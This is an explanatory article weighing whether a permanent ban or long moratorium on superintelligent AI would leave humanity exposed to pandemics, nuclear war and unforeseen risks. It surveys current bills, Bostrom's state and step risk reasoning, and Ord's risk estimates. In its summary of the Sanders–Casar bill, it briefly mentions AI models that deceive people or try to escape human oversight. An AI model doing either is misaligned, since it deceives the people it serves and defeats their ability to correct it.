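# Could a permanent ban or long moratorium on AI leave humanity exposed to other existential risks?

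## What would a ban or a long moratorium on AI forbid?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Examples of such a loss are a collapse of civilization from which the survivors never recover and a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow. Many researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, and scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed stopping its development, either for a limited time or permanently.

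One objection to these proposals is that a halt could remove or postpone the existential risk from AI while leaving humanity exposed to other existential risks for longer. Engineered pandemics, nuclear war, and dangers that nobody has yet foreseen could also end or cripple civilization, and advanced AI might help people prevent them. The strength of this objection depends a good deal on what a halt would forbid and how long it would last, and the proposals differ widely on both.

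### Kinds of AI and kinds of halt

Superintelligence, which remains hypothetical, is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every cognitive task, including scientific research and political persuasion. Narrow AI systems, which people have used for decades, each handle a limited range of tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or flagging fraudulent card payments. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT fit neither description, because they can attempt almost any task a user can put into words but are not capable enough to count as superintelligence. Much of the difficulty in drafting a ban comes from these intermediate systems.

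A pause is a halt meant to last months or a few years. In 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for six months. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a US bill, includes the letter among the findings. A long moratorium lasts for decades or more, or ends only on conditions that may take that long to meet. A permanent ban has no planned end.

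It can be hard to tell in advance whether a halt will be a short pause or a long moratorium. The U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop new construction until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI, which could take a year or a generation. The longer the halt, the stronger the objection that it leaves humanity exposed to other risks. A six-month delay in improving defenses against pandemics would do harm only if a pandemic arrived during those six months, or soon enough afterwards that the defenses were still worse because of the delay.

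### What the proposals contain

The shortest of the current proposals is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, which is one sentence long. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* includes a preamble that describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

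The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories to the Statement, including five Nobel laureates. The organizers' own polling found that 64 percent of respondents agreed with it and 5 percent favored the status quo. But the Statement sets no threshold of computing power and does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree or the public has bought in. It is formally a long moratorium, though it could turn out to be short, depending on research that nobody can schedule. Readers who doubt that scientists could ever agree on the safety of a machine nobody has built will see little difference between the Statement and a permanent ban.

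In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause that applies to different systems. In the press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

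Sanders and Casar had used a broader definition three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, counted any system able to "match or exceed" humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", along with any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, a prosecutor might have argued that chatbots already on sale were illegal. The later wording makes that harder to argue, but its bar is still lower than the Statement's, since a system could exceed people across most domains without far outperforming everyone.

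The sponsors define the pause by a different measure, the amount of computation used in training, the process in which a model learns from data. The House bill sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust it every year. By common outside estimates, training GPT-4 already took more than that, so the pause would cover the leading general-purpose models. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose) or deploy one that was still unreleased. The pause would end when both conditions were met, not on a fixed date, so slow appointments or a dispute over the rules could extend it from months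 to years.

Casar said the bill would also outlaw "AI building AI", meaning systems that improve or design their successors, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would ban models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, and models that deceive people or try to escape human oversight. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The ban is "permanent" in a legal sense. It has no end date, and Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that undoing it would take a new act of Congress. Not everyone who supports the bill claims that the ban should last forever. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable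 future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, granted in the same article that superintelligence could go "extremely right" as well as extremely wrong.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk from superintelligence, drafted the British counterpart, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced it in September 2026. The draft defines superintelligence by what a system can do, with no computing threshold. A system counts as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralize, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

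By the time such a test was met, it might be too late to prosecute anyone, so the draft also covers what ControlAI calls precursors. Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep records of their customers. Ministers would have to write rules against materially improving an AI system's ability to attack computer systems, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money, or develop dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. If a developer's work did improve one of these abilities, the courts would presume that it had carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing other AI systems, would be a crime outright.

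Under the draft, a defendant who deliberately set out to build superintelligence could not escape conviction by showing that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind", including protection from other existential risks. A laboratory that wanted to use superintelligence to end pandemics would still be guilty, and its directors could go to prison for life. The draft has no expiry date and no condition for lifting the prohibition. It would apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, but it would oblige the government to seek a worldwide treaty to the same effect.

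The strictest proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue for stopping the development of more capable AI everywhere, and their draft treaty has no end date. The book suggests that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A limit this low would stop the training of new general-purpose models long before anyone came near superintelligence.

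### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals is law. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which an individual legislator brings without the government's backing. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely pass, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) says legislators often use them to raise awareness of an issue. Writing for PoliticsHome, Sobel pointed to a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians, but they have endorsed ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is a weaker commitment than voting for this bill.

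According to The Standard, Sanders introduced the Senate version of the American act, S. 5493, on September 23, 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committee and were still there in November, when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described the legislation. Landes writes that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in that month's elections, and that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, asked her party to take up the pause and the ban on its first day in control.

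On December 2 Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a speech on the Senate floor. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the session that begins in January 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He has to reintroduce it because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. According to the same report, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, announced shortly before the speech that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models. A company can reverse a voluntary halt like this at any time.

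A new majority does not make the act likely to pass soon. President Trump has promised not to "stifle growth" in AI, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, a requirement close to Sanders and Casar's central demand. If he vetoed the act, they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

### What would stay legal

Almost none of these proposals would forbid AI as such. The Future of Life Institute says the Statement is compatible with AI tools that help solve humanity's most pressing problems. Casar said of his own bill, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." In the December speech covered in Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, Sanders acknowledged that AI can benefit health care and scientific research. Even ControlAI's draft counts a precursor skill only if a system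 can use it without meaningful human direction. The draft would also require ministers to show Parliament that their rules restrict no more than the threat requires.

A ban would leave humanity more exposed to other dangers only where the forbidden systems would have given protection that the permitted ones cannot. A ban on superintelligence would give up little protection against pandemics if narrow AI can design vaccines and detect outbreaks well enough, but a great deal if the decisive defenses are beyond any human team with ordinary tools.

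In one way, a pause on the leading general-purpose models does more harm per year than the ban, because it freezes systems that scientists already use, while the ban gives up help that does not yet exist. The line between permitted and forbidden capabilities may also be hard to draw in biology, where help matters most, because a model that understands viruses well enough to design a vaccine has gone some way toward being able to design a virus. ControlAI's draft would require rules even for harmless capabilities that are liable to give a model the listed skills, and how much useful biology remained legal would depend on how ministers wrote those rules.

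### State risk, step risk and the arithmetic of waiting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk by how they relate to time. A state risk builds up the longer one stays in a vulnerable condition. A family in a house with faulty wiring runs a small chance of fire every night, and the longer they live there, the more likely they are to have one. Nuclear war is a state risk for as long as large arsenals exist, because each year carries some chance of it.

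A step risk is the risk of making a particular transition, such as an airplane's takeoff. Waiting does not reduce this risk by itself, but work done during the wait may, as when mechanics inspect the engines. Building superintelligence for the first time would be such a step, and in this debate "safety progress" means the rate at which research lowers its risk. A halt postpones the step, but in the meantime humanity still faces a background hazard, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI.

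Even a small yearly chance of catastrophe becomes large over many years. If the background hazard is a constant *h* per year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 1 − *h* for one year and (1 − *h*)^*t* for *t* years, so the chance of a catastrophe within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*. With *h* at 0.1 percent, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. The thousand-year figure is lower than the 100 percent given by adding the yearly chances, because each year's hazard applies only if humanity has survived all the earlier years.

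| Background hazard per year | Six months | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

These hazard rates are illustrative, and estimates of the real rate vary enormously. The result depends just as much on the assumption that the rate stays constant. If it instead starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century, as people learn to manage pathogens and weapons by other means, the total chance of catastrophe never rises above about 18 percent, however long humanity waits.

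## Why might stopping AI leave humanity exposed?

Nuclear war and engineered pandemics threaten humanity whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, and building it would add another danger. The existence of these threats is not enough to show that a ban would leave humanity more exposed. That argument also depends on several other assumptions, and a person can accept most of them and still favor a ban.

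### The argument, premise by premise

1. Without superintelligence, humanity faces a background hazard.
2. Other means, such as arms control, better vaccines and narrow AI, will not bring that hazard close to zero.
3. Superintelligence, if it goes well, would lower the hazard greatly.
4. The step risk of building superintelligence is small enough, or research can make it so.
5. Therefore, a halt that lasts long enough brings more total risk than building superintelligence would.

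"Small enough" means small compared with the background risk that builds up during the halt. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would remove the background hazard. If *s* is the step risk, meaning the risk of catastrophe from building superintelligence, then building now gives humanity a 1 − *s* chance of avoiding catastrophe. A ban lasting *t* years gives a (1 − *h*)^*t* chance, where *h* is the annual background hazard. The two chances are equal when *t* = ln(1 − *s*) / ln(1 − *h*). With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the ban becomes the more dangerous choice after about 105 years if the step risk is 10 percent, and after about 693 years if it is 50 percent.

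If a moratorium eventually ends, humanity still has to face the step risk afterwards, so the calculation is different. Suppose the step risk is 20 percent today, the hazard is again 0.1 percent a year, and the halt lasts 50 years. Building now gives humanity an 80 percent chance of getting through. If safety research halves the step risk during the halt, the chance of getting through both the wait and the step is about 86 percent. If the research only lowers the step risk to 18 percent, that chance is about 78 percent, which is worse than building now.

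The conclusion can change if one of the premises is false. If nothing but AI threatened humanity, a ban would expose it to nothing, and building AI would be more dangerous at any step risk above zero. If other means were steadily reducing the hazard, a ban would leave humanity exposed for a while, but the total risk would level off, as it does when the hazard halves every century. A permanent ban would then be safer than building AI whenever the step risk was higher than that total, which was about 18 percent in the example.

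If superintelligence left the hazard unchanged even when it worked as intended, building it would add the step risk to the dangers humanity faced anyway, so the ban would be safer over any period.

The last possibility is that the step risk is very high and will stay high. With a step risk of 95 percent and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the break-even point is about 3,000 years away, so a ban is the safer choice for any halt that a government could plan. Yudkowsky and Soares put the step risk about that high. But Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. If he reads them correctly, they disagree with him mainly about how large the step risk is and how long it would take to lower it.

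### Which technology should come first?

The third premise grew out of Bostrom's discussion, in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), of the order in which disruptive technologies should arrive. He thought a superintelligence could deploy countermeasures against asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, so that such risks "would be virtually eliminated".

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk from the same year, Bostrom (2014) extended the argument to man-made dangers. His example was advanced nanotechnology, which terrorists or armies might use to make new weapons of mass destruction. He argued that humanity should prefer to develop superintelligence first, because it could remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the danger from AI.

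Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence carries a step risk of 20 percent and nanotechnology one of 10 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both steps, and its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If superintelligence comes first and then eliminates the risk from nanotechnology, the chance is 80 percent.

The argument depends on Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually develop every generally useful technology that is possible, unless civilization collapses. If that is right, humanity can choose only the order in which technologies arrive. But a permanent ban that worked would prove the conjecture wrong. Humanity would then face only the risk from nanotechnology, with a 90 percent chance of survival, which is better than either sequence. With two such technologies ahead, the chance would be 81 percent,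 still slightly better than building superintelligence. With three, it would be 73 percent, which is worse. The order of arrival is therefore an argument against a permanent ban only if several other dangerous technologies lie ahead, if the state risks are high, or if the ban is going to fail anyway.

"Eventually" can also mean a long time. *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, gives examples of inventions that came much later than they could have. People flew paper lanterns on hot air before the year 200, but nobody went up in a balloon until 1783. However, a company or an army might gain more from superintelligence than anyone in those centuries stood to gain from a balloon.

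Bostrom was fairly tentative about the argument. He presented it as one rung on a "deliberation ladder", a series of considerations that keep reversing the conclusion, and he saw no reason to think that he had reached the top. He also named ubiquitous surveillance as another possible way to contain nanotechnology. This matters for the second premise because surveillance does not obviously require superintelligence.

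Elsewhere in the talk, Bostrom gave a more general reason to doubt that humanity could stay where it is. He described the human condition as metastable, meaning that civilization can fluctuate within its present range of capability for a while but will probably leave it in the long run, either by going extinct or by reaching technological maturity and settling space. On this view, a permanent ban would block the path to technological maturity but leave humanity exposed to extinction. But Bostrom illustrated the idea with a sketch and did not estimate how long humanity could remain in its present range. The argument against a ban is much weaker if that period is a million years than if it is three hundred.

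In 2014 he does not seem to have thought time was short. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the same reading group's notes on a later part of the chapter, he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. This was a big part of why he thought faster computer hardware progress was probably bad. So he could want superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology but still prefer that it arrive later rather than sooner.

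Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the notes, thought he might be underestimating the state risks. Her argument starts from the fact that none of the roughly 10²² stars astronomers can detect shows any sign of a civilization spreading through space. So at least one step between a star and such a civilization must be extremely hard, and researchers call this step the Great Filter. If it still lies ahead of humanity, something stops nearly every civilization that gets this far. A runaway AI is probably not the cause, because it would spread through space as visibly as its makers would have, so the danger more likely comes before AI.

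The absence of visible alien civilizations is a reason, though not a strong one, to worry about dangers that nobody has identified. The step that makes such civilizations rare may well be in our past, for example at the origin of life, in which case their absence is not evidence about our future. One participant in the discussion also pointed out that an AI could destroy a civilization without going on to colonize space.

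### Long delays and permanent ones

Bostrom is an unlikely critic of a ban, since he made one of the best-known arguments for putting safety ahead of speed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10¹³. If a civilization could run computers around each star at 10⁴² operations per second, and a human mind takes 10¹⁷, humanity would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives for each century of delay, or about 10²⁹ per second. Even if the settlers were biological humans, ten billion to a star, the loss would exceed ten trillion lives per second.

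Bostrom took this as a reason to put reducing existential risk before speed, even though it looks like an argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so it would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For example, if the future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout, one percent of it would be ten million years.

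The figure is about total existential risk, however, so any risk from waiting counts against it. A century of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk if the background hazard is 0.01 percent a year, and a decade adds the same amount if the hazard is 0.1 percent. Waiting ten million years therefore makes sense only for a civilization that is almost perfectly safe while it waits.

*Astronomical Waste* also doesn't support a permanent halt. Bostrom wanted to maximize the chance that humanity would *eventually* settle space, and a permanent ban might bring that chance close to zero. He made this explicit in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which divides existential catastrophes into four classes. One is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. The others are extinction, a future in which humanity reaches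 maturity but in a badly flawed form, and one in which it reaches maturity with good prospects that are later ruined. If humanity cannot reach maturity without superintelligence, then a permanent ban is itself an existential catastrophe, even if everyone under it lives in peace and comfort.

In 2003 no legislature was considering a ban on AI. In 2023 Bostrom told the British magazine UnHerd that he had started to worry that alarm about AI could go too far and end in a permanent ban, although he still thought this unlikely. In his 2026 paper he warns that people might accept a brief moratorium that then becomes a "permaban".

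This warning follows from the reasoning of 2003, although it can look like a change of mind. Suppose a pause would cut the step risk from 20 percent to 10 percent but might never end, and ignore the background hazard. Without the pause, humanity has an 80 percent chance of reaching its long-term future. With it, the chance is 90 percent multiplied by the chance that the pause ends. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11 percent. Someone who cares only about the long-term future can welcome a century's delay and still fear a small chance that it never ends.

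The two papers also apply different moral views. Most of *Astronomical Waste* takes the impersonal view, which counts the good of possible future generations. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age before advanced technology arrived, and should give more weight to speed. In 2026 he still cites the earlier paper as showing that, on the impersonal view, very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk.

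### What a ban could cost

Critics of a ban often conflate three claims about the harm it might do. A ban might expose humanity to other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic that superintelligence would have stopped. It might deprive humanity of a great future, even if nobody died as a result. And it might deny people who are now ill or old the better medicine that would have saved them.

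A moratorium's effect on humanity's long-term future can differ from its effect on people alive today. If a moratorium lasted 50 years without a catastrophe and ended with the safe launch of superintelligence, humanity would have been exposed to other dangers in the meantime, but by luck it would have lost almost nothing of its long-term future. For people who were old at the start, the delay would have been a disaster. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about three billion over 50 years, and superintelligence might have prevented many of them. If ordinary medicine conquered aging during the ban, far fewer people would die before it ended, but nuclear weapons would be just as dangerous.

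The claims also need different kinds of support. Whether a ban leaves humanity exposed depends on how large the background hazard is and how much superintelligence would reduce it. The claim about a forfeited future depends much more on ethics, because many people do not think anyone loses out if possible future people never exist. The claim about the ill and the old depends on what AI can do for medicine, and would hold even if the background hazard were zero.

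The term "existential risk" makes the confusion worse because it covers both extinction and permanent stagnation. *Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes separate names for them. The post argues that preventing extinction would be a priority on most ethical views, and treats the priority of preventing stagnation as a separate question. A critic who says that a ban would increase existential risk may expect a pandemic or a war, or may be counting the ban itself as the catastrophe.

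### Surgery or Russian roulette

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom writes that humanity can choose only between "different risky trajectories". If it forgoes superintelligence, it remains exposed to some existential risk, which he expects to grow as powerful technologies other than AI appear. If it builds superintelligence, it faces new risks from AI but may greatly reduce the others. He suggests that a superintelligence with the right goals could advise on the consequences of major decisions, help states avoid war, and counter new biological weapons.

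Bostrom compares humanity's choice about superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery brings a much higher risk of dying at once, but many healthy years if it succeeds. The patient may do well to wait if a more skillful surgeon is likely to become available, and humanity may likewise do well to wait for safety progress. Bostrom is arguing against a popular comparison with Russian roulette, which Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy called less risky than building superintelligence in a 2023 article. A person who refuses to play Russian roulette is in no danger from the gun, so that comparison suggests that humanity would be safe if it refused to build superintelligence.

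The analogy fits individuals much better than it fits humanity. Everyone now alive will die unless medicine changes radically, so each of us is something like the patient. But humanity replaces its members as they die and has no known age at which it must end. The analogy assumes that humanity has a fatal condition, which is what the premises about the background hazard are supposed to establish.

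Bostrom's life-expectancy models use a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life for the average person and mostly reflects ordinary deaths. At that rate, a person has about a 22 percent chance of dying during a ten-year wait. If the background risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, humanity faces a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over the same period. His models may justify large gambles for the sake of people now alive, but one cannot use them to show that a ban would leave humanity as a whole more exposed.

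Developing superintelligence differs from bypass surgery in other ways. Surgeons can quote survival rates from many thousands of earlier operations, but no such record exists for superintelligence. A patient consents to the operation, while superintelligence would put at risk billions of people who never agreed to it. Other people live on when a patient dies, whereas extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and on the impersonal view that is by far the greater part of the loss.

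Bostrom is open to some halts, though he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. If he had to compress it into advice, he would suggest moving quickly toward the capability for superintelligence and then being prepared to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers would have the actual system to study. The exposure argument gives almost no reason to object to such a short pause, because little background risk builds up in a few months.

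## How large are the risks with advanced AI and without it?

Nobody can directly measure the existential risk from building superintelligence or the risk humanity faces without it, so the case for or against a long halt rests on estimates. The best-known estimates of both are in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, which covers the next hundred years. He put the risk from AI at 10 percent, about as large as all the other risks combined, which come to almost 9 percent. But both numbers are mostly Ord's own judgment, and other people who have studied the question disagree with him by factors of a hundred or more.

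### Natural risks

The best evidence concerns natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the total natural risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If that risk were high, our species would probably not have lasted so long. This reasoning also covers hazards that nobody knows about, which an estimate built from a list of hazards could miss.

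"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" assumes a constant extinction rate *μ*, so the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is roughly one in a million, and the paper treats any higher rate as practically impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year the chance is 10 percent, so the paper rejects higher rates with only modest confidence. If the record begins with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the same 10 percent criterion lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01 percent a century. These are upper limits, and the true risk could be much lower.

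Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that humanity's 200,000-year record of survival is evidence of a low extinction rate, even though only species that survive long enough to develop science can study their own past. In a very dangerous world, most such species would have developed science unusually fast, so their records would be short. Suppose a species typically lasts a thousand years and would normally need a million years to develop science. The few that succeeded would typically do so after only about a thousand years. When the researchers modeled the development of science as a single chance event, correcting for this bias changed their limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two.

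The bias would be serious only if science took a nearly fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years. They find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Other evidence fits a low extinction rate. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and asteroids more than five kilometers wide hit Earth about once every six million years.

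However, the limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined since prehistoric times. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a research review, mentions risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that natural hazards may interact with the fragilities of modern civilization. Hunter-gatherers did not depend on power grids or food from other continents. The survival record is also evidence only about extinction, not about a collapse or tyranny from which humanity never recovers.

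The method is almost useless for human-made risks because the record is so short. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. With the same 10 percent criterion, humanity's survival over those 81 years rules out only a yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war above about 2.8 percent, and nobody in this debate believes the risk is that high.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, over four times their most cautious upper limit for natural causes. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and most of the disagreement about nuclear war as an existential risk is about how likely such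 a war is to cause extinction.

### Catastrophe and extinction

A war or pandemic could kill billions of people without ending humanity or its long-term prospects. The most credible route from nuclear war to a global catastrophe is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team's estimates that famine could kill over two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and over five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Another team expects much less soot in the atmosphere and milder effects. Even under the worst of these estimates, as many as three billion people would survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

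The same is true of natural pandemics. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90 percent of the indigenous population, by one estimate. To end humanity, a disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilize nearly all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural disease could do this.

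An engineered pathogen could be more dangerous than a natural one, because its makers could combine properties that rarely occur together. In one scenario in the review, an agent with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone falls ill. Even so, the scenario's source describes a collapse of civilization, which people might or might not recover from.

In 2024 a group of leading biologists warned of another biological danger, "mirror bacteria", and called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like left and right gloves, and those of mirror bacteria would have the opposite handedness to those of all existing life. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the group thought such bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. They could then spread through ecosystems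 and cause lethal infections on a huge scale. The review gives no probability for this, which would be hard to calculate for an organism that does not exist.

Anyone deciding on a ban should count the deaths from a nuclear winter, even if humanity would eventually recover. But a nuclear winter adds to the background existential hazard only if humanity never recovers. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, and one such war in a hundred would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The existential hazard from nuclear war is then 0.01 percent a year, and a critic of a ban who used 1 percent would overstate it a hundredfold.

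Catastrophes can also make one another worse, so the separate estimates may understate the danger. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of a world recovering from nuclear war that cannot muster the resources to divert an asteroid. They still consider total extinction "a very high bar", even for several disasters together.

### Ord's table

Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source by about 2120.

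| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | In percent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
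| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 | 17% |

If engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks are independent, the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from any of them over a century is 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50, or about 0.916. The chance of at least one such catastrophe is therefore about 8 percent a century, or 0.09 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) does the century calculation and concludes that these risks together may be about as large as the risk from AI.

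The remaining non-AI entries add only about 0.3 percentage points, so the case against a ban depends heavily on the three largest. If the step risk of superintelligence is 10 percent and the background hazard includes all of Ord's non-AI entries, a permanent ban becomes the more dangerous choice after about 115 years, or after about 3,300 years if the three largest entries are excluded.

Those three entries are also the hardest to check. "Unforeseen" risks have no known mechanism to study. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the "other" category covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Ord considers unforeseen risks about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, which the post describes as surprising.

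It is reasonable to set the unforeseen risk above zero. Almost nobody in 1920 would have listed nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think technologies that do not yet exist may well be the greatest direct risk of extinction. Ord's 2020 table has no separate entry for mirror life, which biologists began to warn about publicly in 2024. But we can't tell from these examples whether the right figure is 1 in 30 or 1 in 300, and scientists warned about mirror life before anyone had built it.

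The yearly figure of 0.09 percent also assumes the risk is spread evenly over the century. McAleese treats synthetic biology and nanotechnology as step risks, which come with a technology's arrival instead of building up year by year. If the most dangerous technologies are 50 years away, a ten-year halt now would add much less than the 0.9 percent that the yearly figure implies, but a halt that lasted until they arrived could add much more.

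### How far to trust these numbers

Ord warned readers not to take his estimates as objective or precise. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and thought each could easily be three times too high or too low. His three largest non-AI risks combine to about 8 percent a century, but the total would be about 24 percent if all three estimates were three times too low, and about 3 percent if all three were three times too high. The errors could well run in the same direction, since one person made all the estimates.

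*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether even a factor of three is wide enough, and suggests that people may remain unsure by orders of magnitude after years of research. The published figures for engineered pandemics differ by far more than three. Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates includes one by biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie equivalent to about 0.02 percent a century. Ord's figure is about 175 times higher. In a reply to Ord, James Fodor put the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002 percent over a century, though he asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously either.

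Part of the gap arises because Fodor counted only extinction. But his estimate is more than 16,000 times lower than Ord's, and the difference in definitions is unlikely to explain all of that. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the philosopher David Thorstad has also criticized Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high.

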